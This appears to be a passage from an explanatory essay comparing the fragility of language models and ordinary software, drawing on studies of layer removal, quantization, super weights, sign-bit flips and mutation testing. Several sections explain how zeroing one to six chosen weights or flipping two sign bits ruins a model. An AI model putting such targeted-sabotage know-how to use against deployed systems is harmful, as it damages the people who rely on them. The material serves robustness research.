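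The researchers then tested which skills the damaged models had lost. They gave the models 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Llama-3.1-8B got many more of these wrong when layers near its middle were removed, so it had lost some arithmetic skill as well as the ability to write out a long solution. Without layer 23, Qwen-2.5-7B often failed to close its brackets when it wrote code. Mistral-7B without layer 24 still solved problems but kept producing rambling text after giving the answer.

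Retraining didn't fully restore these skills. After Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers from Llama-3.1-8B, its score on the maths problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. They then retrained all the remaining weights on the original model's own solutions, which raised the score to 51.5% at best. Their main experiments had to fit on a single graphics chip, so they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

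Another experiment suggests why deleting a late layer often does limited harm. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the prediction for the current token but had very little effect on predictions for later tokens. These layers seem to refine the current prediction, with each layer working mostly independently of the others. In actual use, the damage can still build up because the model has to continue from any wrong digit it writes.

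### Rounding every weight

Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes nearly every weight. Developers typically store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values per weight but cuts the memory for 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.07. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are 0.01 apart, so rounding each weight to the nearest value changes it by at most 0.005. A layer multiplies thousands of weights by thousands of inputs and adds up the results, and the rounding errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. If 10,000 errors of similar size are independent, their total is typically only about 100 times as large as one of them.

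Rounding a model's weights usually does little damage. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that rounding Llama-7B's weights and activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to 8 bits raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 5.83. This means that the probability the model typically gives the correct next token fell from about 18%, or 1 in 5.68, to about 17%. Models also remain usable at 4 bits, and Gromov and colleagues rounded theirs to 4 bits before the repair training.

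An unusually large weight can make the rounding much less accurate. If the group above also contained a weight of 1.42, sixteen values would have to cover a range of 1.5 and would be 0.1 apart. Every ordinary weight would then become either −0.08 or 0.02. Engineers limit this by rounding weights in small blocks, often of 64 or 128, so that one large weight affects only the others in its block.

The activations have the same problem. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70. When Yu and colleagues kept one exceptionally large activation at full precision and rounded the rest, perplexity rose only to 7.80. They traced such activations to individual weights.

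### A single weight that ruins a model

In Llama-7B, the source was one weight among nearly 7 billion. When Yu and colleagues set it to zero, the model wrote gibberish. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and the average score on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, close to guessing on most of them. When they restored that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights instead, the average score fell by less than one point.

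They called the first kind a super weight and found between one and six in each model they examined. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) later repeated the deletions, setting super weights from the original work to zero in five models, and gave the clearest before-and-after figures. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

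| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Too large to compute | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Too large to compute | 80.8% | 25.1% |

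OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Only the Mistral result comes from a single edit, but it is as bad as any other in the table.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested three newer Llama models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, this time picking the weights by size alone. Setting two of the largest weights to zero had no measurable effect on any of the five models. They conclude in the abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't search these models with the original method, which looks for unusually large activations. Yu's team had already shown that deleting thousands of large weights does little harm. The result confirms that size is a poor guide to importance, but the five models may still have super weights.

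The same weights matter whatever the text is about. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest activations in all 1,000 passages they tried. Further training to follow instructions doesn't seem to change where super weights are either. Yu and colleagues found them in the same places in the chat versions of two models as in the originals.

Changing a super weight can be much safer than deleting it. When Yu's team multiplied the super weights by factors up to three, some of the increases slightly improved the models' scores.

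### How the damage spreads

The super weights that Yu's team found all belong to the last step of a layer's calculation, usually in one of the first few layers. In this step the layer multiplies an intermediate list of numbers by a matrix of weights. Each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

Here $X_{ik}$ is the $k$-th intermediate number for token $i$, and $W_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to the $j$-th number in the result. Normally each product $X_{ik}W_{jk}$ is small. If there are 10,000 products, each about 0.002 in size with random signs, they add up to something like 0.2, and deleting one weight changes the total by about 1%.

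A super weight multiplies an intermediate number that is already exceptionally large. If that number is 200 and the weight is 2, their product is 400 and the other 9,999 hardly matter:

$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

Yu's team calls the result a super activation. It appears at the same place whatever the prompt. The skip connections carry it through the rest of the network at almost the same size, because later layers add their corrections without removing it. Setting Llama-7B's super weight to zero shrank the super activation by 75%, which shows that the weight creates most of it.

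All the later layers learned to work with this large number present. Normalisation is probably one reason they fail when it shrinks, although Yu's team doesn't trace this step. Before a layer in a Llama model uses its input, it divides the whole list by the list's typical size. In a list of 4,000 numbers, each about 1 in size except for a single 400, the typical size (the root mean square) is 6.4, so an ordinary number reaches the layer as 1/6.4, or about 0.16. If the 400 falls to 100, the typical size drops to 1.9 and the ordinary numbers arrive as about 0.53, more than three times as large as before. Changing one number therefore alters every input to the layer, and the same happens in each later layer.

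The damage can also spread from one token to others through attention. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) found that removing super weights from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models reduced later tokens' attention to the first token. Researchers disagree about how general this link is.

Removing the super weight makes the model more likely to output stopwords, which are common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. According to a summary by Apple, where most of Yu's team worked, the super activation normally suppresses them. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of a comma rose about tenfold.

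Losing the super activation accounts for only part of the damage. When Yu's team deleted the super weight but restored the super activation, the average test score rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of what it had lost. Perplexity remained very high, at 721. The super weight also contributes to the calculation for every other token, and restoring the super activation doesn't repair that.

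### Two reversed signs

Image networks can be just as sensitive to a small edit. Each stored weight has one bit for its sign, so reversing that bit turns 0.3 into −0.3, for example. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, reversed two chosen sign bits in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and reduced its accuracy by 99.8%. If the original classified 80% of images correctly, the damaged version would classify about 0.16% correctly, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

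Reversing two sign bits also reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to zero. Yet in tests on 48 image classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that reversing as many as 100,000 sign bits at random often did little harm. Protecting a small fraction of the sign bits made the models much more resistant to deliberate damage.

### Why the average and the worst case differ

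In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ranked the weights of Llama-2 by importance, meaning how much they estimated the loss would rise without each one. In the version with 7 billion weights, perplexity on Arabic text was originally 6.77. Deleting the least important 3% of weights left it at 6.77, deleting a random 3% raised it to 7.90, and deleting the most important 3% raised it to 127,208.

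The random deletion removed about 200 million weights and left a usable model, partly because almost all of those weights were single terms in very long sums. The deletion was also likely to miss the one super weight that Yu's team lists for this model, since a random 3% of the weights has a 97% chance of not including it. A single weight picked at random has about a one in 7 billion chance of being the super weight.

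A researcher could therefore delete a million different weights one at a time and still miss the one that ruins the model. An average over all the weights would also barely reflect that weight's effect, because it is one of nearly 7 billion. Methods that search for the most damaging weight have the opposite bias, since they don't measure how rare such a weight is.

Changing a single weight that isn't a super weight can also ruin a model. In the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues reset one number in the first layer's normalisation step to its value before training, and perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224. Picking uniformly at random from Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 32,000. Multiplying the same number by ten raised perplexity to 4,363, while altering two others in the same step made no noticeable difference. Each number in this step rescales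 one entry in every token's list of numbers, so it affects far more of the calculation than most weights do.

In both sizes of Llama-2, Zhang's team singled out two positions in the list as most sensitive, and the super weight on Yu's list writes its output to one of them. Because the two teams used different methods, this overlap makes it less likely that either finding came from a quirk of the method used.

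A network can recover quickly from even severe damage. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the most important 1% of the weights in the smaller Llama-2, its perplexity on Chinese text was over 250 million. Training on 2,000 Chinese samples brought it down to 6.05, and the model's performance on English recovered too. The recovery depended on retraining the deleted weights. When the researchers held those weights at zero during the same training, perplexity on Chinese was still 674.

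### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the science questions was only somewhat worse, at 60.5%.

A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and each wrong option 0.05. If damage makes all four probabilities 10,000 times smaller, the correct answer still has the highest of the four, and the model is still scored as correct. In an ordinary conversation, thousands of other words would be more probable than any of the four, and the model would write one of those instead.

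Subramanian and colleagues attribute OLMo-7B's smaller drop to its size. That seems doubtful, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large and both fell to the level of guessing. The drop may also be smaller because the later study deleted only two of the four super weights that Yu's team lists for OLMo-7B.

Wesel found a larger gap between the two measures in the Qwen3 model. Asked what to order at a noodle restaurant, the damaged model produced "Oh Oh" followed by rows of asterisks. It still scored better than guessing on MMLU, because Wesel scored the test by comparing only the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. The gibberish depended on an unusually high temperature, and at ordinary settings the model often ended its reply immediately.

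The gap also appears after milder damage. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used a standard compression method to delete half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then asked it the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly both ways, the compressed model could still choose the right answer from the list but no longer produce it without the list for 12% in English and 39% in Swahili.

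The correct answer had usually slipped only a few places in the model's ranking. In these cases its first token typically ranked third or fourth, and the model normally writes only the token it ranks first. In a subset of the questions across all the languages, the deletion reduced the share answered correctly at the first attempt from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with at least one correct answer in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

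Asking a damaged network to write answers is a better test of its usefulness to users than asking it multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice scores help show what the network can still calculate, but studies that report only those scores, including much of the work on deleting layers, make networks look sturdier than users would find them.

### Which models researchers have tested

The layer experiments covered models with up to 70 billion weights, and Yu's team identified super weights in models with up to 30 billion. Anyone can download the weights of all these models, most of which date from 2023 or 2024. None of the experiments used the leading closed models, whose weights outsiders can't edit.

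A model's design may matter more than its size. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Wesel adapted the search for super weights to four such open models. Three still produced coherent text after the suspected weights were deleted, but the Qwen3 model broke down after losing three weights.

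Wesel suggests that most of these models avoid super weights because their training spreads the tokens evenly among the experts, which keeps any single weight from becoming indispensable. Qwen3's training balanced the load more loosely, so its experts could specialise more. Wesel didn't test this explanation, which would require training large models both ways. The three sturdier models also had very large activations that the search couldn't trace to a weight, so their critical weights, if they have any, may be in a part of the network that the search didn't cover.

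*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a few experts play a pivotal role in many open mixture-of-experts models. According to Wesel, removing three such experts from the Qwen3 model disables about 0.046% of its weights. That is still millions of weights, so it isn't evidence that a single edit would do as much damage as removing these experts.

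## Theory: why most edits fade out, and whether code and weights can be compared

Many random edits leave a program passing its tests, and removing one weight rarely harms a language model unless that weight is a super weight. Software testers use a chain of four steps to explain why many program edits cause no test failures, and the same chain fits trained networks fairly well. It also helps with the harder question of whether an edited line of code can sensibly be compared with an edited weight.

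### From an edited line to a failed test

An edit makes a test fail only if four things happen in order. The program must run the altered code (reachability), and that code must change the program's state, the values it holds in memory (infection). The wrong value must then carry through to the output (propagation), and the test must check the part of the output that is wrong (revealability).

*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) illustrates the chain with a subscription service. A customer has 10 in a wallet, and a month's membership costs 10. The program takes the payment, marks the customer as an active member, and then cancels the membership if the wallet has fallen below zero. Suppose an edit changes `<` to `<=`, so the program also cancels at exactly zero. A test that charges this customer for a month runs the altered line, which wrongly cancels the membership. The membership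 is still cancelled when the test ends, but the test checks only that the payment went through and that the wallet is empty, so it passes.

With 20 in the wallet, the altered line would have run without changing anything, and the chain would have stopped at the second step.

The chance that a test notices an edit is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. With invented numbers:

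$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.30$$

Each step in this example is more likely than not to happen, but the edit still goes unnoticed 70% of the time. If the tests are carelessly written and the last step's probability is 0.2, the chance of noticing the edit falls to about 8%.

Developers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but this addresses only the first step. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), warns that coverage measures whether code runs, not whether the tests check its behavior. In one case, random edits exposed a serious flaw in the Arkis protocol that coverage figures had not revealed and that attackers could have used to drain funds.

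### What 1.1 million test runs showed

Du and colleagues made 43,577 small edits to ten Java projects and followed them through more than 1.1 million test runs. They recorded the program's state when the edited method finished and again when the test finished, then compared both with an unedited run. They ran the unedited program ten times so they could ignore values that vary even without an edit. They left out runs that never reached the edit, so they have no figure for how often runs reach it.

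Four of the projects show the pattern. The percentages are shares of all the runs that reached an edit:

| Project | What it does | State changed when method finished | State changed when test finished | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joda-money | Handles sums of money | 64.3% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| commons-cli | Reads typed commands | 73.8% | 68.2% | 58.5% |
| jfreechart | Draws charts | 67.7% | 65.8% | 39.7% |
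| jline-reader | Edits typed input | 77.1% | 74.8% | 22.0% |

The last step varied most between projects. In joda-money, 95% of the runs that ended with a changed state failed the test, compared with 29% in jline-reader. A wrong sum of money is probably easier to check for than a wrongly drawn chart or a misplaced cursor.

The kind of edit mattered too. One kind removed a call to a method that returns no value, which is about as close as the experiment came to deleting a line. These edits left the state different at the end of the test in 58% of runs, but only 14% of runs failed, so most of the deletions that changed the final state went unnoticed. Boundary changes, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, also caused few failures, but for a different reason. They changed the final state in only about 30% of runs, because the two versions differ only when the compared values are equal. When they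 did change the state, the test usually failed.

In 25 to 53% of failing runs, the edited method ended abnormally, usually with an error that stopped the test before it could check any results. Checks that developers had written into the program caused up to 57% of these abnormal endings. Training code without such checks does not give these warnings. OpenAI's reversed sign completed the first three steps but not the fourth, because everyone was asleep.

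The rates describe single test runs, but an edit is neutral only if it passes every test. In commons-cli, an average of 48 tests ran each edit, and the suite caught 90% of the edits. If each of those 48 runs had an independent 58.5% chance of failing, practically no edit that the tests reached would have survived. Some did survive, so the runs can't be independent, and the same edits must fade in test after test. Multiplying average rates is therefore a poor way to predict whether a particular edit will survive.

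These results also bear on the objection that neutral edits are just faults that weak tests missed. On average, 51.8% of the surviving edits had changed the program's state at a point the researchers could observe, so a stricter test could in principle have caught them. Not all of these edits are necessarily faults, since a changed internal value may be harmless, as it was in some of the bubble sort variants. The remaining edits had no observable effect on any input in the existing tests.

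### Operations that discard information

A wrong value can also disappear while the program runs. Petke, Clark and Langdon (2021), in *Software Robustness*, call this failed disruption propagation and trace it to operations that discard information.

Suppose $x$ is a whole number from 1 to 20, with every value equally likely, and the program uses it only to decide whether $x$ exceeds 10. A faulty line adds 1 to $x$ first. This turns 3 into 4, which is still not above 10, and 15 into 16, which is still above it. The answer changes only when $x = 10$, so the fault has no effect on the answer in 19 cases out of 20. The comparison reduces twenty possible values to two, or about 4.3 bits of information to 1 bit, and the 3.3 bits it discards usually include the change made by the fault.

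If the program doubled $x$ instead, the disturbance would always survive, because doubling gives a different result for each value of $x$ and so loses no information. Petke, Clark and Langdon therefore argue that a disturbance can vanish only if later code loses information, and that it is more likely to vanish when more information is lost.

Information loss must be necessary for an error to disappear, because if every state led to a different output, a wrong state would always produce a wrong output. But the amount of information lost is only a rough guide to how likely an error is to disappear. For example, if the faulty line added 10 instead of 1, the answer would change for every $x$ from 1 to 10, which is half the cases, even though the comparison would discard just as much information as before.

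MD5, which Danglot and colleagues tested, is a stronger counterexample. It turns a text of any length into a 128-bit digital fingerprint. A text of 100 random bytes contains 800 bits, so MD5 discards at least 672 of them, far more than the comparison with 10 does. Yet two different texts almost never produce the same fingerprint by chance. The number of possible results and whether neighbouring values share a result seem to matter more than the number of bits discarded. This would also help explain why the programs in that experiment tolerated adding 1 to a number better than reversing a true-or-false value, which has no neighbour except its opposite.

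*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a check can miss an error. The check may have no access to the wrong value, or the value may no longer be wrong by the time the check runs. Developers can address the first problem by giving the check more access, but once the state has become correct again, they could only have caught the error by checking earlier.

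### Very deep calculations

In *Dissipative Polynomials*, Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) tested how far a disturbance travels. They generated ten random expressions, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications nested several hundred levels deep. In each expression they replaced one randomly chosen part and compared the results for 1,001 values of $x$ between −1 and 1.

Nine of the ten changes left the final result identical for every value of $x$. The tenth, which was the closest to the output at 47 levels below it, altered the result for only 26 values of $x$, typically by about 0.00000005.

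Langdon and colleagues explain that even addition loses information, because 99 + 1 and 98 + 2 both give 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fault that turns the 99 into 100 still changes the sum to 101. Here, multiplication and rounding removed the disturbance. The constants all lay between −1 and 1, so multiplying often shrank a difference, and in one expression a single multiplication cut it from about 1 to about 0.0001. With constants larger than 1, many of the multiplications would have enlarged the difference instead. The computer stored each number in 32 bits, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 0.8, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so a difference of 0.00000001 can disappear when the program adds it to 0.8.

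Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, avoided rounding by using whole numbers. The study tested ten expressions evolved by genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by combining parts of the most successful ones over many generations. The expressions had evolved to produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. After 1,000 generations, they had between 771 and 131,159 parts each. In each of 20 tests, Langdon replaced the value at every part with a random number, for a total of 9,743,720 disturbances. The output stayed the same 99.7% of the time. Adding 1 to each value, a much smaller change, gave almost the same result.

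The share of disturbances that survived fell exponentially with the number of levels $d$ they had to pass through:

$$\text{share surviving} \approx e^{-d/k}, \qquad k \text{ between 3 and 5}$$

If $k$ is 4, each level stops about 22% of the disturbances that reach it. About 8% survive ten levels and 0.7% survive twenty. We would expect a curve of this shape if every level had the same chance of stopping a disturbance.

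Langdon also looked at what stopped the disturbances, for those of +1 that ended at the same place in all 20 tests. A fifth ended at a multiplication by zero, which gives zero whatever the other number is. Nearly all the others ended at a function that looks up an earlier answer and returns a default value if there isn't one. In these places the disturbed code was doing nothing useful, which seems to explain much of the 99.7%. Evolved programs accumulate a lot of such code, but human programmers try to delete it.

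### How far this applies to real software

Langdon concludes that software in general is not fragile, and the 2021 paper compares its nested expressions to the layers of function calls in a large software system. The Java measurements don't fit this very well, because 85 to 93% of the disturbances still present when the edited method finished were also present at the end of the test.

The difference has several causes. An evolved expression passes everything upwards through one number at a time, so a disturbance that disappears at one level can't return. An ordinary program also writes values to memory, files and databases, where a wrong value can stay until something overwrites it. Du and colleagues counted a difference anywhere in the state that the test could access, even if it didn't affect a final answer. Many tests also call a method almost directly, with far fewer than twenty levels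 in between.

Estimates for Java also vary widely. Du and colleagues note that earlier studies put the share of faults that vanished or went unnoticed at anywhere from 0 to 56.4%, and suggest that the kind of edit may explain some of the variation.

The information-loss account probably describes a real mechanism, but the rates from evolved expressions are weak evidence about ordinary programs. In most of the Java projects' runs where an edit went undetected, the edit left no difference by the end of its own method or the test didn't check what had changed. Long chains of calculation contributed less, but they may matter more in a complete system, where a request can pass through many more layers than a test of one method does.

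### The same steps inside a neural network

Changing one weight nearly always completes the first two steps. An ordinary language model uses almost all its weights for every token, and changing one usually alters a sum at least slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model, this holds only for tokens that reach the edited expert.

Much of the information loss comes at the end, when the serving code picks one token. A choice among 32,000 tokens carries at most 15 bits of information. If "cold" has a probability of 80% and the runner-up has 5%, an edit that shifts both by one percentage point will still leave "cold" ahead. Chauvin and colleagues could detect such small changes because they recorded the probabilities.

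An edit is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If it changes the chosen token in one place out of 200, an answer of 500 tokens has about a 92% chance of containing at least one change. Everything after that change may be worded differently, though the new answer may be just as good.

### Is code fragile because it is code?

*The Paradox of Robustness*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that changing a single line of an imagined AI agent, hand-programmed to work out the consequences of its actions and choose the best, would almost certainly break it. When a commenter asked whether that wasn't true of every computer program, the writer replied that it depends on how people describe the system. They describe a neural network in terms of its weights, which tolerate slight changes, but describe A* search, a standard method of finding the shortest route, in terms of single lines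 of code, which generally don't.

The commenter answered that this is a fact about the programming language, not the algorithm. They said A* search would be robust if it were written as the weights of a network, and a trained network would stop being robust if it were written out in Python with one line for every arithmetic operation. The commenter wanted a measure of distance between algorithms that didn't depend on the language. The writer decided their own thoughts were too confused to continue and added a note to the post.

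"Almost certainly" is too strong, because many randomly edited programs still pass their tests. But most single-line deletions in the Java experiments failed, so the difference between lines of code and weights still needs an explanation.

The commenter's Python example can be tried on paper. Part of the network might look like this:

```
p = 0.013 * x[0]
s = s + p
p = -0.021 * x[1]
s = s + p
```

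A model with 7 billion weights would need about 14 billion such lines. Deleting the last line here removes one product from the sum, which is the same as setting that weight to zero. Deleting the third line makes the program add the first product twice, an error of about the same size. Either deletion affects only one small term in a sum of thousands, so the model will almost always work as before. The network is therefore just as robust when written this way in Python as it was in a file of weights.

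Now suppose every product has its own name, such as `p1` or `p2`. If the line that defines `p2` is deleted, the next line refers to a name that doesn't exist, and Python stops with an error. The arithmetic hasn't changed, but nearly half of all single-line deletions now crash the program. So the commenter's example fails in one version and works in the other, which supports the more general point that fragility depends on notation.

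The example in the other direction is less convincing. A hand-built network for A* search would have to make exact comparisons. One unit might test whether a whole number $x$ exceeds 10 by checking whether $wx > 10.5$, with the weight $w$ set to 1. Small changes to the weight do no harm, since any value from 0.96 to 1.04 gives the right answer for every whole number. But if someone sets the weight to zero, the answer is always no, and the search will probably go wrong unless something else in the network makes the same comparison.

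A number can be changed slightly, whereas a deleted line is gone entirely. This advantage applies to numbers in general, including those in ordinary code, such as Graham's spam threshold of .9. Redundancy is a separate property, which a trained network has plenty of but a hand-built network would have only if its designer added it.

Programmers can add redundancy to code as well. *Simple versus Short*, a post on the mathematics of learning, gives each symbol of a program a small chance $h$ of being misread when the computer uses it. This puts code on a continuous scale, like weights. A program that fails after any misreading fails with a probability of roughly $h$ for each symbol it reads once. If the computer runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, at least two runs have to go wrong:

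$$3h^2(1-h) + h^3 \approx 3h^2$$

When $h$ is 1%, this lowers the failure rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The calculation assumes that each run misreads the symbol independently. A permanent edit would spoil all three runs in the same way, just as the same software fault disabled both of AT&T's duplicate processors. To survive a permanent edit, a program would need three separate copies of the code, and the few lines that count the votes would still be vulnerable.

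So neither code nor weights are fragile by nature. Real programs are fragile largely because programmers try to write everything once. When Bland moved Apple's six copies of an algorithm into one function, the code became easier to test, but a mistake in that function would then affect all six uses. Training involves no such effort to avoid repetition. *Simple versus Short* raises the possibility that training favours error-correcting solutions, but its mathematics concerns an idealised form of learning, and nobody knows whether the result holds for neural networks.

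The commenter's reply therefore corrects the explanation for the difference, but the difference remains. Nobody runs a language model as 14 billion lines of Python, so anyone predicting the effect of one edit has to consider each system in the form people use.

### What would count as an equal edit

Comparing one line of code with one weight makes networks look very robust. One of the larger Java programs had nearly 500,000 lines and Llama-7B has nearly 7 billion weights, so a line is about 14,000 times as large a share of its system as a weight is. A line can also contain an entire decision, while a weight is usually one term in a sum.

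Measuring edits as a share of the system removes that mismatch, but networks still tolerate random damage better than code does. Deleting a random 3% of Llama-2's weights left it usable, while deleting the same share of a 500,000-line program at random would remove 15,000 lines and almost certainly stop it from compiling. Deliberate edits are different, because changing one carefully chosen weight can ruin a model.

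The effect of flipping one bit in a weight depends heavily on which bit it is. In the bf16 format, a weight has one bit for its sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it by less than 1%. Image networks often tolerated random flips of the sign bit. But flipping the top exponent bit of the same 0.02 weight multiplies it by $2^{128}$, to about $7 \times 10^{36}$. In most parts of a network, a number that large would swamp the other values and probably ruin the output.

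Nearly all weights are smaller than 2, so nearly every weight has a bit that is dangerous to flip. About one random bit flip in 16 would hit such a bit, whereas deleting a random weight has a one-in-billions chance of hitting a super weight. The odds differ for the same network because the definition of an edit has changed. A flipped bit in source code usually turns one character into another. In a name, that tends to cause an error before the program runs, but in a comment it does nothing. It isn't obvious which system would tolerate bit flips better, and the answer would depend on how much of the source file was comments.

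The LessWrong commenter's idea of a distance between algorithms suggests measuring edits by how much behaviour they change. Taken literally, this makes the comparison circular, because if two edits are equal only when they do equal damage, no system can be more fragile than another. It would be more useful to compare removing one feature from a program with removing one skill from a model. In the email program Pine, altering one loop disabled sending mail. Removing one layer damaged Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic, but a layer contains hundreds of millions of weights and affects other skills too. Nobody has a list of a model's skills that matches the list of a program's features.

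In practice, the best unit of comparison is probably an edit that is likely to happen. Developers change lines of code and sentences in prompts, and faulty chips flip bits. Hardly anyone deletes a single weight except in an experiment. Using this unit means giving up on one overall ranking, but it fits the risks faced by people who run these systems.

### Finding the fault and repairing it

Software and models also differ in how developers fix their failures. Boyd Kane (2025) argues in *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI* that a person can read the code of ordinary software, follow the steps that led to a failure and correct the mistake. A model's bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of a large part of its training data rather than one bad item. FineWeb, a popular training dataset, contains about 11.25 trillion words, which would take one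 person more than 85,000 years to read. Developers therefore retrain the model with more or different data and test it again. Even if the behaviour stops for the prompts they try, it may still appear for others.

A commenter under *AI Is Not Software*, another LessWrong post, compares explaining a model by its code to explaining a person by chemistry. The code produces the behaviour, but reading it rarely shows why the model gave a particular answer.

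Kane's claims are somewhat too favorable to ordinary software, and Kane admits in a note that they don't hold for systems spread over many computers. Cloudflare's engineers could have prevented their outage in at least four places, and Linux developers often have to correct their own repairs. Still, a programmer can sometimes see that a repair works for every input. Anyone who understands Apple's duplicated `goto fail` can tell that deleting it restores the check for all websites, but nobody can read a model's weights well enough to tell that an edit works for every input.

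Many AI failures do have a location, which is the best reply to Kane. xAI traced Grok's extremist posts to old instructions, Anthropic traced Claude's poor answers to faults in its servers, and OpenAI found the reversed sign in its training code. If a single edit caused a failure, a record of past changes will often show it. Kane's argument is strongest for behaviour that no single edit caused, such as a habit the model picked up from millions of documents.

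An edit to the weights may be the easiest kind to repair. If the developers kept a copy of the original file, a program can compare it with the edited one, find the changed number and restore it exactly, even if nobody understands what the number does.

A fault in training code is harder to fix, because after correcting the line the developers still have to retrain the model, which could take months for one like BLOOM, or try to repair its weights with further training. Either way they get a different model, with different mistakes even on inputs unrelated to the fault, and they have to test all of it again. Deleting the extra line in Apple's code, by contrast, changes only how the program checks signatures.
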